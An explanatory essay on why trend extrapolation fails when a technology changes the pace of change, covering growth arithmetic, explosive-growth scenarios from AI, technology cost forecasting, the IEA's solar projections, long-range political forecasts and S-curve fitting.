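# Why trend extrapolation fails when a technology changes the pace of change, and what that means for long-range planning

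## Trends, growth rates and the scale of change

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing its past pattern. Businesses use it to forecast sales and stock over months, and demographers to forecast populations over decades. It works as long as the process behind the figures stays much the same, but it can fail badly when a new technology changes how fast many things grow at once, as farming and industrial science did. Anyone planning twenty years ahead therefore has to decide whether to assume the pace of recent decades will continue, expect a different pace, or make plans that work in either case. This decision is difficult because the evidence covers many decades of steady growth but very few changes of pace.

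A trend is a regular pattern in how a measured quantity has changed over time. It can be a straight line or a curve, and the textbook chapter *Time series patterns* also allows for a trend that rises for a while and then falls. Extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a past trend beyond the data. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about, so a forecast made in 2026 about 2046 has a horizon of twenty years.

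To extrapolate a trend, an analyst fits a line or curve to historical figures and extends it. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies that applied the method to technologies, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. The basic assumption, according to the forecasting researcher Armstrong (2001) in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, is that the variable will keep behaving as it has in the past. This assumption allows for change. As the textbook chapter *What can be forecast?* explains, forecasters normally assume that "the way in which the environment is changing will continue into the future". They would expect an economy that has gone through booms and busts, for example, to go through more of them.

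The assumption that a trend will continue becomes riskier as the forecast horizon lengthens. Armstrong quotes Mark Twain, who calculated that the lower Mississippi had shortened by 242 miles in 176 years, and concluded that in another 742 years it would be a mile and three-quarters long. Over twenty years, the same rate would shorten the river by about 27 miles, which does not seem absurd. Most statistical methods in use in 1985 made no allowance for the length of the horizon. As Gardner and McKenzie observed that year in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, they continued a trend unabated however distant the date.

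### Level, growth rate and acceleration

A forecaster who extrapolates from the past has to choose which part of it to continue. The simplest choice is the level, or size, of a quantity, which means predicting that next year's figure will equal this year's. Another is the growth rate, the proportional change per year. If an economy grew 3% last year, the forecaster predicts 3% again next year, and the yearly additions get bigger because each 3% applies to a larger total. The forecaster can also continue the change in the growth rate and predict that if growth has risen from 2% to 3%, it will rise again.

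These choices lead to very different forecasts. The futurist Herman Kahn gave the example of a country whose economy grew 2% a year for a long period and 6% a year for the last ten. If growth continues at 2%, the economy will be 1.5 times its current size after twenty years. At 6%, it will be 3.2 times its current size. Kahn thought the choice of rate should depend on why growth had risen. The country might be catching up with richer ones, for instance, or its economy might have become permanently more dynamic.

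Continuing the acceleration gives far less stable answers. Growth in Kahn's country rose by four percentage points, which was also a tripling. If it rises by four more points in each coming decade, to 10% and then 14%, the economy ends up nearly 10 times larger. If it triples again in each decade, to 18% and then 54%, the economy ends up about 390 times larger. The record fits both rules equally well. Armstrong reviewed eight studies of forecasts that included an acceleration term and found that it improved accuracy in one and reduced it in five. None of the eight covered a situation where one would expect the term to help, so they are evidence against using it routinely but don't show whether it helps in exceptional cases.

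The world economy may be one of those cases. Tom Davidson examined the question in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation. Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and if that trend continues, it will keep growing at about that rate until 2100. But growth in gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that acceleration continues, growth will reach 30% a year within a few decades.

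### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and grow by about 3% in their first year. The first grows linearly, gaining 0.03 every year. The second grows exponentially, gaining 3% of its current level every year. The third grows hyperbolically, which means its growth rate is proportional to its level, so it grows at 6% a year once it has doubled and 12% a year once it has quadrupled. Its level after *t* years is 1/(1 − 0.03*t*).

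| Years from the start | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 1.90 | 2.43 | 10 |
| 33 | 1.99 | 2.65 | 100 |

After ten years, the hyperbolic quantity is only a tenth larger than the linear one. With ordinary measurement error, a decade of data might not be enough to tell which process is at work. The hyperbolic formula reaches infinity four months after year 33. No real quantity can become infinite, so any process that follows such a curve must depart from it before then.

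Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its present growth rate. For slow growth, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, which gives 35 years at 2% a year and about 23 at 3%. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but in the hyperbolic example the first doubling takes nearly 17 years, the second a little over 8 and the third about 4.

On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. Linear growth makes a straight line, exponential growth makes a steepening curve, and hyperbolic growth makes a curve that turns almost vertical as it nears the finite date at which it would reach infinity. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth makes a straight line on this axis, and the line's slope shows the growth rate. Linear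 growth flattens, since a constant addition is a shrinking share of a growing total, while hyperbolic growth still curves upward.

The same history can show steady or accelerating growth depending on the axes and the starting date. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman plotted estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BC. On an ordinary axis they look like a hockey stick, and on a logarithmic axis they still curve away from the best straight line. They fell close to a straight line only when Roodman also rescaled time, giving equal space to each tenfold reduction in the time remaining until 2047, when the fitted curve reaches infinity. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky drew two logarithmic charts from this history. The chart that starts in 1950 shows a nearly straight line, which readers may be tempted to extend, while the one that starts in 5000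 BC shows a line that keeps getting steeper.

### Twenty years at 3% and at 30%

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At a rounded rate of 3% a year, the economy would be 1.03 times its original size after one year, 1.03 × 1.03 times after two years, and 1.03²⁰, or about 1.8, times after twenty years.

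If the economy grew by 30% a year, a benchmark in the debate about AI and growth, it would double every 2.6 years and be 190 times its original size after twenty years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines "explosive growth" as a year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest earlier value, which excludes a mere rebound from a slump. Davidson uses the same 30% threshold, about ten times today's growth rate.

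Suppose instead that growth runs at 3% for ten years and at 30% for the next ten. The first decade multiplies the economy by 1.34 and the second by 13.8, which makes 18.5 times in all. Other dates for the switch give other results:

| Growth switches from 3% to 30% | Size after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.8 |
| After 15 years | 5.8 |
| After 10 years | 18.5 |
| After 5 years | 59 |
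| At once | 190 |

Moving the switch forward by one year makes the final economy 26% larger. An error in today's rate has a smaller effect. If the true rate is between 2.5% and 3.5%, steady growth over twenty years multiplies the economy by between 1.64 and 1.99, and the top of that range is 21% above the bottom. A twenty-year forecast therefore depends more on whether and when the rate changes than on how precisely anyone measures it today. More data would not necessarily reveal the date. If the switch comes after ten years, an analyst working just before it will have seen another decade of steady 3% growth.

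Some people expect the switch to faster growth very soon. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) models a scenario suggested by the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher: growth stays at its historical 2.07% a year until the end of 2026, jumps to 15% in 2027 and holds at 30% from 2028. By the end of 2046, the world economy would be about 168 times its size at the end of 2026, compared with 1.5 times on the historical trend. The paper also models a scenario based on a study by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will raise output only modestly.

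Thirty percent growth is extreme. *The limits to explosive growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes it as unprecedented even for developing countries during rapid catch-up, and treats the studies by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu as useful thought experiments with limited methods. But the point about timing also holds for smaller jumps. If growth doubles from 3% to 6% after ten years, the economy reaches 2.4 times its starting size after twenty years instead of 1.8 times, which makes it a third larger.

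Growth can also slow down, and Karnofsky lists stagnation and collapse as possible futures alongside an explosion. If growth stops after ten years, the economy ends up a quarter smaller than in the steady-growth forecast. Unless the economy collapses, missing a slowdown causes a much smaller forecasting error than missing a large acceleration.

This arithmetic compares the sizes of errors but doesn't give the probability that the growth rate will change. A planner with good reason to put that probability at one in a thousand could reasonably work with 3% growth. The choice is less simple if there is a 5% chance of a switch to 30% growth after ten years, because the most likely result is still an economy 1.8 times larger, but the average over all possible results is 2.6 times.

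### Technologies that change many trends at once

Economic output is a stand-in for the scale of change, which is how much the world alters in a fixed period, such as a year or a decade. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates how much this scale has varied. A few hundred thousand years ago, humanity needed about a million years to expand its productive capacity enough to support one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it needed two centuries. Today the world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes. To convey the present scale, Karnofsky describes 2019 as much like 2018, noticeably different from 2010 and hugely different from 1980.

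The growth rate of output measures the scale of change imperfectly. The historian Ian Morris, whom FAI quotes, argues that even a century of growth at 3.5% could not simply produce more of what exists now, because the economy would be about 30 times larger and the world lacks the resources for 30 copies of the present one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, as expecting growth to stay at 5% a year right up to that moment. On this view, growth figures would show no early sign of the largest change in history.

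Most new technologies barely alter the scale of change. Computer chips, for example, have been getting faster for decades, so a forecaster who extends that trend has already allowed for the next faster chip. Kahn recommended simple extrapolation on the understanding that the trend already includes the rate of innovation. But a few technologies have changed how fast other things improve. Farming raised growth by supporting more people at higher densities, who had more ideas and could specialise, and industrial science brought a second rise of comparable size. AI might bring another if it can do most of the work of production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against much confidence in that estimate.

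A technology that changes the pace of change is hard to recognise in advance. Roodman names the printing press and the World Wide Web as ideas that let other ideas spread faster. Yet the web arrived in the middle of the period since 1950 that Karnofsky charts as a nearly straight line. Evidently a technology can speed up the spread of ideas without visibly raising the growth rate of world output.

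Historical data are also least useful for forecasting the effects of large changes. Armstrong ranked four sources of data for extrapolation: the historical record, analogous situations, laboratory experiments and field experiments. He ranked the historical record first for small changes and last for large ones, for which he ranked field experiments first. Nobody can run a field experiment on the world economy, so planners have to rely on lower-ranked sources.

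### Why twenty years is a hard horizon

Over shorter horizons, a planner can look for the technology itself. Bostrom points out that most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use, and that technologies that will reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably exist as laboratory prototypes. Twenty years is long enough for breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine today. At that range, it is also hard to know whether to rely on the recent steady growth trend or the long-run acceleration. Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and increasing weight to the acceleration for more distant dates.

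There is also reason to doubt the twenty-year figure. Bostrom notes that twenty years is a convenient distance for predicting upheaval, because it is close enough to get attention and may be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career. From the 1940s onwards, people often predicted human-level machine intelligence in about twenty years, and up to 2014, when Bostrom was writing, the expected date had receded by about one year per year. Planners can reasonably discount any single prediction of this sort, but that does not make it safe to assume the recent trend will continue.

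People still have to make long-term commitments. In the United States, states and metropolitan areas must draw up transport plans that cover at least twenty years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Planning Assistance and Standards* (2016) allows planners to count as "available" future federal funds extrapolated "at historic rates of increase". Individuals make similarly long commitments. A student who starts a degree at eighteen in 2026 will be thirty-eight in 2046, with more than half of a working life still to come.

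## Why extrapolation is a sensible default, and how well it has done

Every long-term plan needs assumptions about future costs, demand and incomes, and the easiest assumption is usually that past trends will continue. Extrapolation requires only past figures, and anyone can measure its error later. It has also done well in forecasting the costs of individual technologies, where researchers have tested it most thoroughly. There is much less evidence on forecasts more than ten years ahead, and almost none of it covers a shift in the general pace of change.

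### Why a simple trend can beat an expert

Herman Kahn defended simple extrapolation in an essay for the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded in 1961. He claimed that journalists and social commentators had often used it to predict the future better than highly skilled scientists and engineers.

Kahn's explanation was that experts have trouble allowing for innovation. They know the obstacles in their field but not how anyone will overcome them, because if they knew a better method they would already be using it. A forecast based on known methods leaves out future inventions. The trend already includes the rate of innovation, so someone who extends it doesn't need to know what the next inventions will be. He added that extending the trend can look to an expert like ignorance of the difficulties.

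Kahn gave no figures to support his claim, but later research on energy costs provides some. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of likely values. Others came from simple models that extend past costs. Overall, the models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. But all the methods, including the trend models, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

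Fear of ridicule may explain some of the experts' caution. Gambhir, a researcher whom Quartz interviewed about solar costs, said that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that much in a decade. Gambhir also warned that prices might reach a point where they stop falling. Solar prices rose slightly in early 2021, when polysilicon, a raw material for the panels, became much more expensive.

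Kahn expected the growth of world population and gross world product to slow eventually, as richer people chose to have fewer children and work less, and he thought forecasters had to understand when and why such curves would flatten. He also observed that few analysts had successfully projected a single country's population twenty or thirty years ahead, although world population had grown fairly steadily for thirty years.

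### How forecast error grows with the horizon

A trend forecast is more useful if it comes with an estimate of its likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one for technology costs. They started from a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the general form, a technology's cost changes by a roughly constant percentage each year, and that percentage differs greatly between technologies. The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 prices) to $0.82 in 2013. The price of coal, by contrast, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over the last 150 years, with no long-term trend.

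Their model is a random walk with drift. Let *y*ₜ be the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, so that equal steps in *y* stand for equal percentage changes in cost. Each year's value is the previous year's value plus a constant and a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

The constant *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change. The shock *n*ₜ averages zero and has variance σ², which measures how widely the shocks scatter. For solar modules, *μ* was −0.10, so costs fell by about 10% a year on average. The standard deviation σ was 0.15, so a typical shock was larger than a typical year's progress.

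Shocks in this random walk model are permanent. If a shortage makes solar modules 15% more expensive than expected this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. By contrast, a forecaster who fits a straight line through all the data assumes that the price will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

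The forecaster doesn't know the true drift and has to estimate it by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. Call this estimate *d*. The forecast for *τ* years ahead is then *y*ₜ + *dτ*. The actual result will be *y*ₜ + *μτ* plus all the shocks that arrive in those *τ* years. Subtracting the forecast from the result gives:

error = *τ*(*μ* − *d*) + the sum of *τ* future shocks

The variance of the error follows in three steps:

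1. The variances of independent shocks add up, so *τ* future shocks have a combined variance of *τ*σ².
2. The estimate *d* is an average of *m* yearly changes, each with variance σ², so its own variance is σ²/*m*. The forecast multiplies any mistake in *d* by *τ*, which multiplies the variance by *τ*² and gives *τ*²σ²/*m*.
3. The past shocks that distorted *d* are independent of the future shocks, so the two variances add up:

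variance = σ²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With twenty years of data, the formula gives these results:

| | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from future shocks | 5σ² | 20σ² |
| Variance from a mistaken drift | 1.25σ² | 20σ² |
| Total variance | 6.25σ² | 40σ² |
| Standard deviation (typical error) | 2.5σ | 6.3σ |

With twenty years of data, extending a forecast from five years to twenty makes the typical error about two and a half times as large. At five years, most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. At twenty years, error in the estimated drift contributes just as much, and at longer horizons it contributes more. With only five years of data, the variance of the twenty-year forecast error would be 100σ², where σ² is the variance of one year's shock. With unlimited data it would still be 20σ², because more data doesn't reduce the uncertainty from future shocks.

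Forecasters also have to estimate σ. Dividing the squared error by the estimated variance instead of the true variance multiplies its expected value by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), or about 1.12 with twenty years of data. But the formula assumes that the true drift never changes, so it does not account for a structural break.

### The test on 53 technologies

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past years, using only the data up to each year, and compared them with what happened next. They collected cost data for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources, household goods, foods and DNA sequencing. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For the remaining 53, they made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years, each from six years of data.

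The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what the plain formula predicted. Shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction, so they cancelled out less than independent shocks would. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon, partly because they chose the strength of the correlation to fit those errors. They needed a value of 0.63, while the individual series gave an average of about 0.25. The series were too short to show which value is closer to the truth.

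The corrected formula gives a wide range for costs twenty years ahead but a high probability that they will be lower than today's. For a technology with solar's drift and shocks and twenty years of data, the central forecast after five years is 61% of today's cost, with a 95% range from 23% to 162%. After twenty years, the central forecast is 14%, with a range from 1% to 177%. Yet the chance that the technology will cost more than it does today falls from about 15% at five years to 6% at twenty, because the drift builds up faster than the typical error. Using 33 years of solar data, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

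Their results also support using a long history. Forecasts improved as the data window grew from 4 years to 16, the longest in their main test, as they should if the drift stays constant. Some of the series contained structural breaks, which added to the measured errors but were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

This is good evidence for extrapolating the cost of a technology that is already improving. It is weaker evidence for extrapolation in general, because Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by using the full history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Experts did badly there too, and for several decades their forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Progress was also slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond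 eleven years, but few series were long enough to test this.

The data also don't include a change in the growth regime of the world economy. Farmer and Lafond mention longer-term studies of computing that found faster-than-exponential improvement, and they suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of fifty years or less. A planner looking twenty years ahead could be well inside such a span or close to its end.

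Careful tests like this are rare. Tsai and colleagues started from 5,498 articles and read 327 in full to find the 25 studies in their review. One criterion was that the researchers had tested their forecasts on data held back when fitting the curve.

### Experience curves

An older method, which Wright proposed in 1936, links a product's cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, rather than to time. On the resulting curve, called an experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey reports in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the cost of solar panels has fallen 20–25% per doubling.

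In practice, experience curves and time trends have given similar forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that experience curves did only slightly better, and that both usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. The two methods agree when production grows at a steady rate, because the doublings then come at regular intervals. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year, and a time trend will show the same rate.

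The forecasts diverge when the pace of production changes. If cumulative production starts doubling every eighteen months, the experience curve implies that costs will fall by about 14% a year, while the time trend still implies 7%. Experience curves can therefore account for one kind of acceleration, but only if the planner can forecast production. The planner must also decide whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, compared models with different assumptions about how far experience spreads between regions and between versions of the technology. Equally defensible models gave materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate.

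### How the International Energy Agency underestimated solar power

Production is harder to extrapolate than cost, and solar power shows how forecasters can miss in both directions. Planners around the world use the scenarios in the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report from the International Energy Agency (IEA). For years, its main scenario projected that the world would keep installing about as many solar panels each year as it had in the latest year of data. Installations instead grew rapidly, and Koomey explains that each new edition started from the higher figure and projected another flat line. The IEA extrapolated the level of yearly installations when it could have extrapolated their growth.

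Koomey found two inconsistencies in this projection. The scenario assumed that governments would renew their existing policies, but if those policies had caused the past growth, renewing them should have allowed more growth. And if the world installed 100 gigawatts (100 billion watts) of solar panels a year for two decades, the experience curve implied that panels would become much cheaper, which should have led people to buy more. Koomey suspected that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on solar and wind power, perhaps to represent the difficulty of running a grid on them.

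Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, energy researchers at LUT University in Finland, reviewed every edition from 1993 to 2022. They report in the solar trade publication pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were far too low. In the most ambitious scenario of the 2022 edition, yearly solar installations peaked at 657 gigawatts in 2040, but the world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024 alone.

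A planner who treated the main scenario in the IEA's *Outlook* as a forecast would have expected far too little solar power. IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* points out that the *Outlook* contains scenarios, "not predictions or forecasts". A scenario shows what would follow from certain assumptions, so a wrong result isn't necessarily a forecasting error. But this doesn't resolve Koomey's objection that the results didn't follow from the assumptions.

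Extending the growth rate would have led to the opposite mistake. Solar energy grew by 42.5% a year between 1983 and 2013, and Farmer and Lafond calculated that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an IEA scenario, designed to include a high share of renewables, in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. By 2025, solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Since electricity generation uses about 40% of the world's primary energy, that is roughly 3% of all energy, while Farmer and Lafond's calculation implies more than 10% for that year.

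Solar power therefore grew far faster than in the IEA's scenarios but far more slowly than the old exponential trend. Its output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 27% a year, well below the earlier 42.5%. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. They noted that someone extrapolating nuclear power's growth in 1980 would have been much too optimistic.

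The argument over the IEA's record continues. In November 2026, *Chart of the Day* (Hannam, 2026) reported on a new book about the IEA's repeated underestimates. Days later, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reported the agency's latest forecast of 3.6 terawatts of new solar from 2026 to 2031. That averages 600 gigawatts a year, almost exactly the 605 gigawatts that the world installed in 2025.

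The flat line may be right this time. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports a fall in total renewable installations this year, although it expects a surge afterwards. According to pv magazine, the IEA's 2025 *Outlook* expected solar installations to stall at about their 2024 level under existing policies, largely because solar is hard to integrate into power systems. But anyone who predicts a flat line every year will be right once growth stops, so a success by 2031 would be only weak evidence for the method.

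### Forecasts at ten years and more

Costs and installations come with yearly figures, which make it possible to check old forecasts. Many long-range forecasts are about inventions or events, and their accuracy is much harder to establish. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for systematic checks of forecasts with horizons of at least ten years. He was working for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts when making grants. He concluded that past exercises teach little, and gave seven reasons:

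1. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but not how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.
2. Some precise forecasts were still hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.
3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%.
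4. Most exercises had no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people, to show how hard the questions were.
5. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies ever went back to check the results.
6. Very few studies could show what made some forecasters more accurate than others. That would require a controlled experiment or something close to it.
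7. The questions, training and methods in old exercises may differ too much from those of a modern organisation for the results to carry over.

The missing baseline is the most serious gap for anyone deciding whether to extrapolate. We can't tell from a record of expert successes and failures whether experts beat a simple trend unless someone also calculated the trend's prediction.

Kahn's best-known forecasts show how hard the record is to interpret. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright reported that a panel of eight experts had judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The panel gave its best ratings to forecasts such as cheap high-capacity communication and widespread business use of computers, and its worst to ones such as human hibernation for months or years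 and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 forecasts to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He finds them overconfident even if they meant only that each forecast was likely. But without a baseline, he can't say whether 45% was a good score for forecasts this ambitious.

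The score is also weak evidence about extrapolation, because most of the list concerned particular inventions rather than measured trends. Kahn and Wiener themselves considered broad long-term trends much easier to project than sequences of unique events. But they also wrote that a projection without surprises could be the most probable of a thousand possible futures and still have less than a 1% chance of coming true.

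In 2013, Fye and colleagues published a larger study of old technology forecasts. Its results don't establish whether long-range forecasters do better or worse than chance, although this is disputed and some readers think the results show that they do worse. Comparing forecasts with chance requires a null model, which is an estimate of how often random guesses would have come true. A random guess about whether a country's borders will expand, shrink or stay the same has a one-in-three chance of being right. But nobody can list all the alternatives to a forecast that general immunisation will be available in 2000, so any estimate of how often random guesses would succeed is partly arbitrary. Muehlhauser considered the study's methods unusually transparent and commissioned a follow-up from the same researchers, but he found neither study's null model convincing.

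### Twenty-five-year forecasts in world politics

One later study avoids several of these problems because its forecasters gave probabilities for precise questions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had collected thousands of political and economic forecasts for an earlier project, mostly looking up to five years ahead. Experts in that project struggled to beat simple extrapolation of past frequencies when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock had also asked a few groups for forecasts ten and twenty-five years ahead, and the last of those forecast periods ended in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results.

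Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers counted people as specialists if they worked on the subject professionally. Across the two years, 15 were specialists on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders.

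They graded each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The table combines the results for all three horizons.

| | Average Brier score | Share of forecasts above 50% that proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.034 | 23% |
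| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.057 | 45% |
| Borders: specialists | 0.097 | 24% |
| Borders: others | 0.092 | 27% |

The specialists clearly did better than the others on nuclear weapons, giving higher probabilities to the countries that went on to test them and raising fewer false alarms. At ten and twenty-five years, they beat two mechanical rules by wide margins. One rule always predicted no change, and the other gave every country the true average frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, specialists and others did about equally well, and both beat the average-frequency rule. Errors on borders grew about two and a half times faster with the forecast horizon than errors on nuclear weapons.

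The results count against the claim that nobody can forecast politics twenty-five years ahead. They also show that knowledge of particular cases can improve on a crude extrapolation that treats every country alike. But Tetlock and colleagues warn against broad conclusions. The groups were small, and the forecasters had about a minute for each country. They also had to choose probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, although many events were less than 10% likely, and 65% of their answers were zero.

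The study hardly tests whether anyone can foresee a technology that makes many things change faster at once. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving variables, for which between 5% and 25% of cases would change in twenty-five years. They described this as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Forecasters could do well by knowing which few countries were likely to change.

People often underestimate how much the chance of an event grows over a long period. If an event has the same independent probability *f* each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. A 2% chance each year becomes 33% over twenty years. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening in the first five years raised that chance too little for longer periods. Planners who think a sudden change is unlikely in any one year could make the same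 mistake.

A good record in a quiet period also doesn't show who would have forecast best in a crisis. The 1997 group estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. For the first ten years, the nuclear specialists put it at 5% on average and the others at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists earned the better (lower) Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. For events this rare and severe, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

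## How a trend breaks

The error formula for trend forecasts assumes that the true rate of change stays fixed. Real trends depart from this assumption in four main ways:

- In saturation, growth slows towards zero as the quantity nears a limit.
- In a discontinuity, the level jumps once and growth then resumes at the old rate.
- In a structural break in the rate, growth moves to a new rate and stays there.
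- In feedback, the growth rate comes to depend on the level, so it keeps changing as the quantity grows.

The table applies each of these to a quantity that starts at 1 and grows by about 3% in its first year.

| | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| The 3% trend continues | 1.81 | 3.26 |
| Saturation, with a limit of 3 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| Discontinuity: ten extra years of progress arrive at once in year 10 | 2.43 | 4.38 |
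| Structural break: growth rises to 6% in year 10 | 2.41 | 7.72 |
| Feedback: the growth rate is proportional to the level | 2.50 | None: the formula reaches infinity in year 33 |

After twenty years, the jump, the break and the feedback process have reached almost the same level, so the level alone is not enough to tell them apart. Twenty years later they are far apart. The jump leaves the quantity permanently a third above the old trend, while the break has raised it to more than double the trend, and that gap is still widening. Feedback can be less extreme than in this example, because its effect depends on how strongly growth responds to the level.

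### Saturation and top travel speeds

Growth that saturates usually follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The best-known version is the logistic curve, for which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give this equation:

d*y*/d*t* = *k*(1 − *y*/*L*)*y*

Here *y* is the level, *L* is the limit and *k* is the growth rate while *y* is far below *L*. At first the bracket is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. The yearly additions are largest at the curve's inflection point, where *y* is half of *L*, and then shrink.

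An analyst can estimate *k* from early data, but those data contain very little information about the limit, *L*. Suppose *k* is 3% and the level has reached 5. Growth is then 2.85% a year if *L* is 100, and 2.985% if *L* is 1,000. With random noise of 2% a year, an analyst would need more than 200 yearly readings at that level before the difference equalled even one standard error.

Perfect data might not help either. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their limit, whatever that limit is, so data from before that point can't reveal it. Early sales of a new product can mislead in a similar way, because the first buyers may behave differently from the majority, who determine the size of the market.

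Forecasters who fit S-curves to early data tend to conclude that growth is about to slow. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters then repeatedly predicted an imminent world peak while production kept rising. In July 2020, a paper predicted that COVID-19 would infect a total of 14.12 million people, but by the following year there had been at least ten times as many cases. The review *Forecasting* (2020) attributes part of this bias to the fitting procedure. Whatever program the analyst uses, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make the bias worse.

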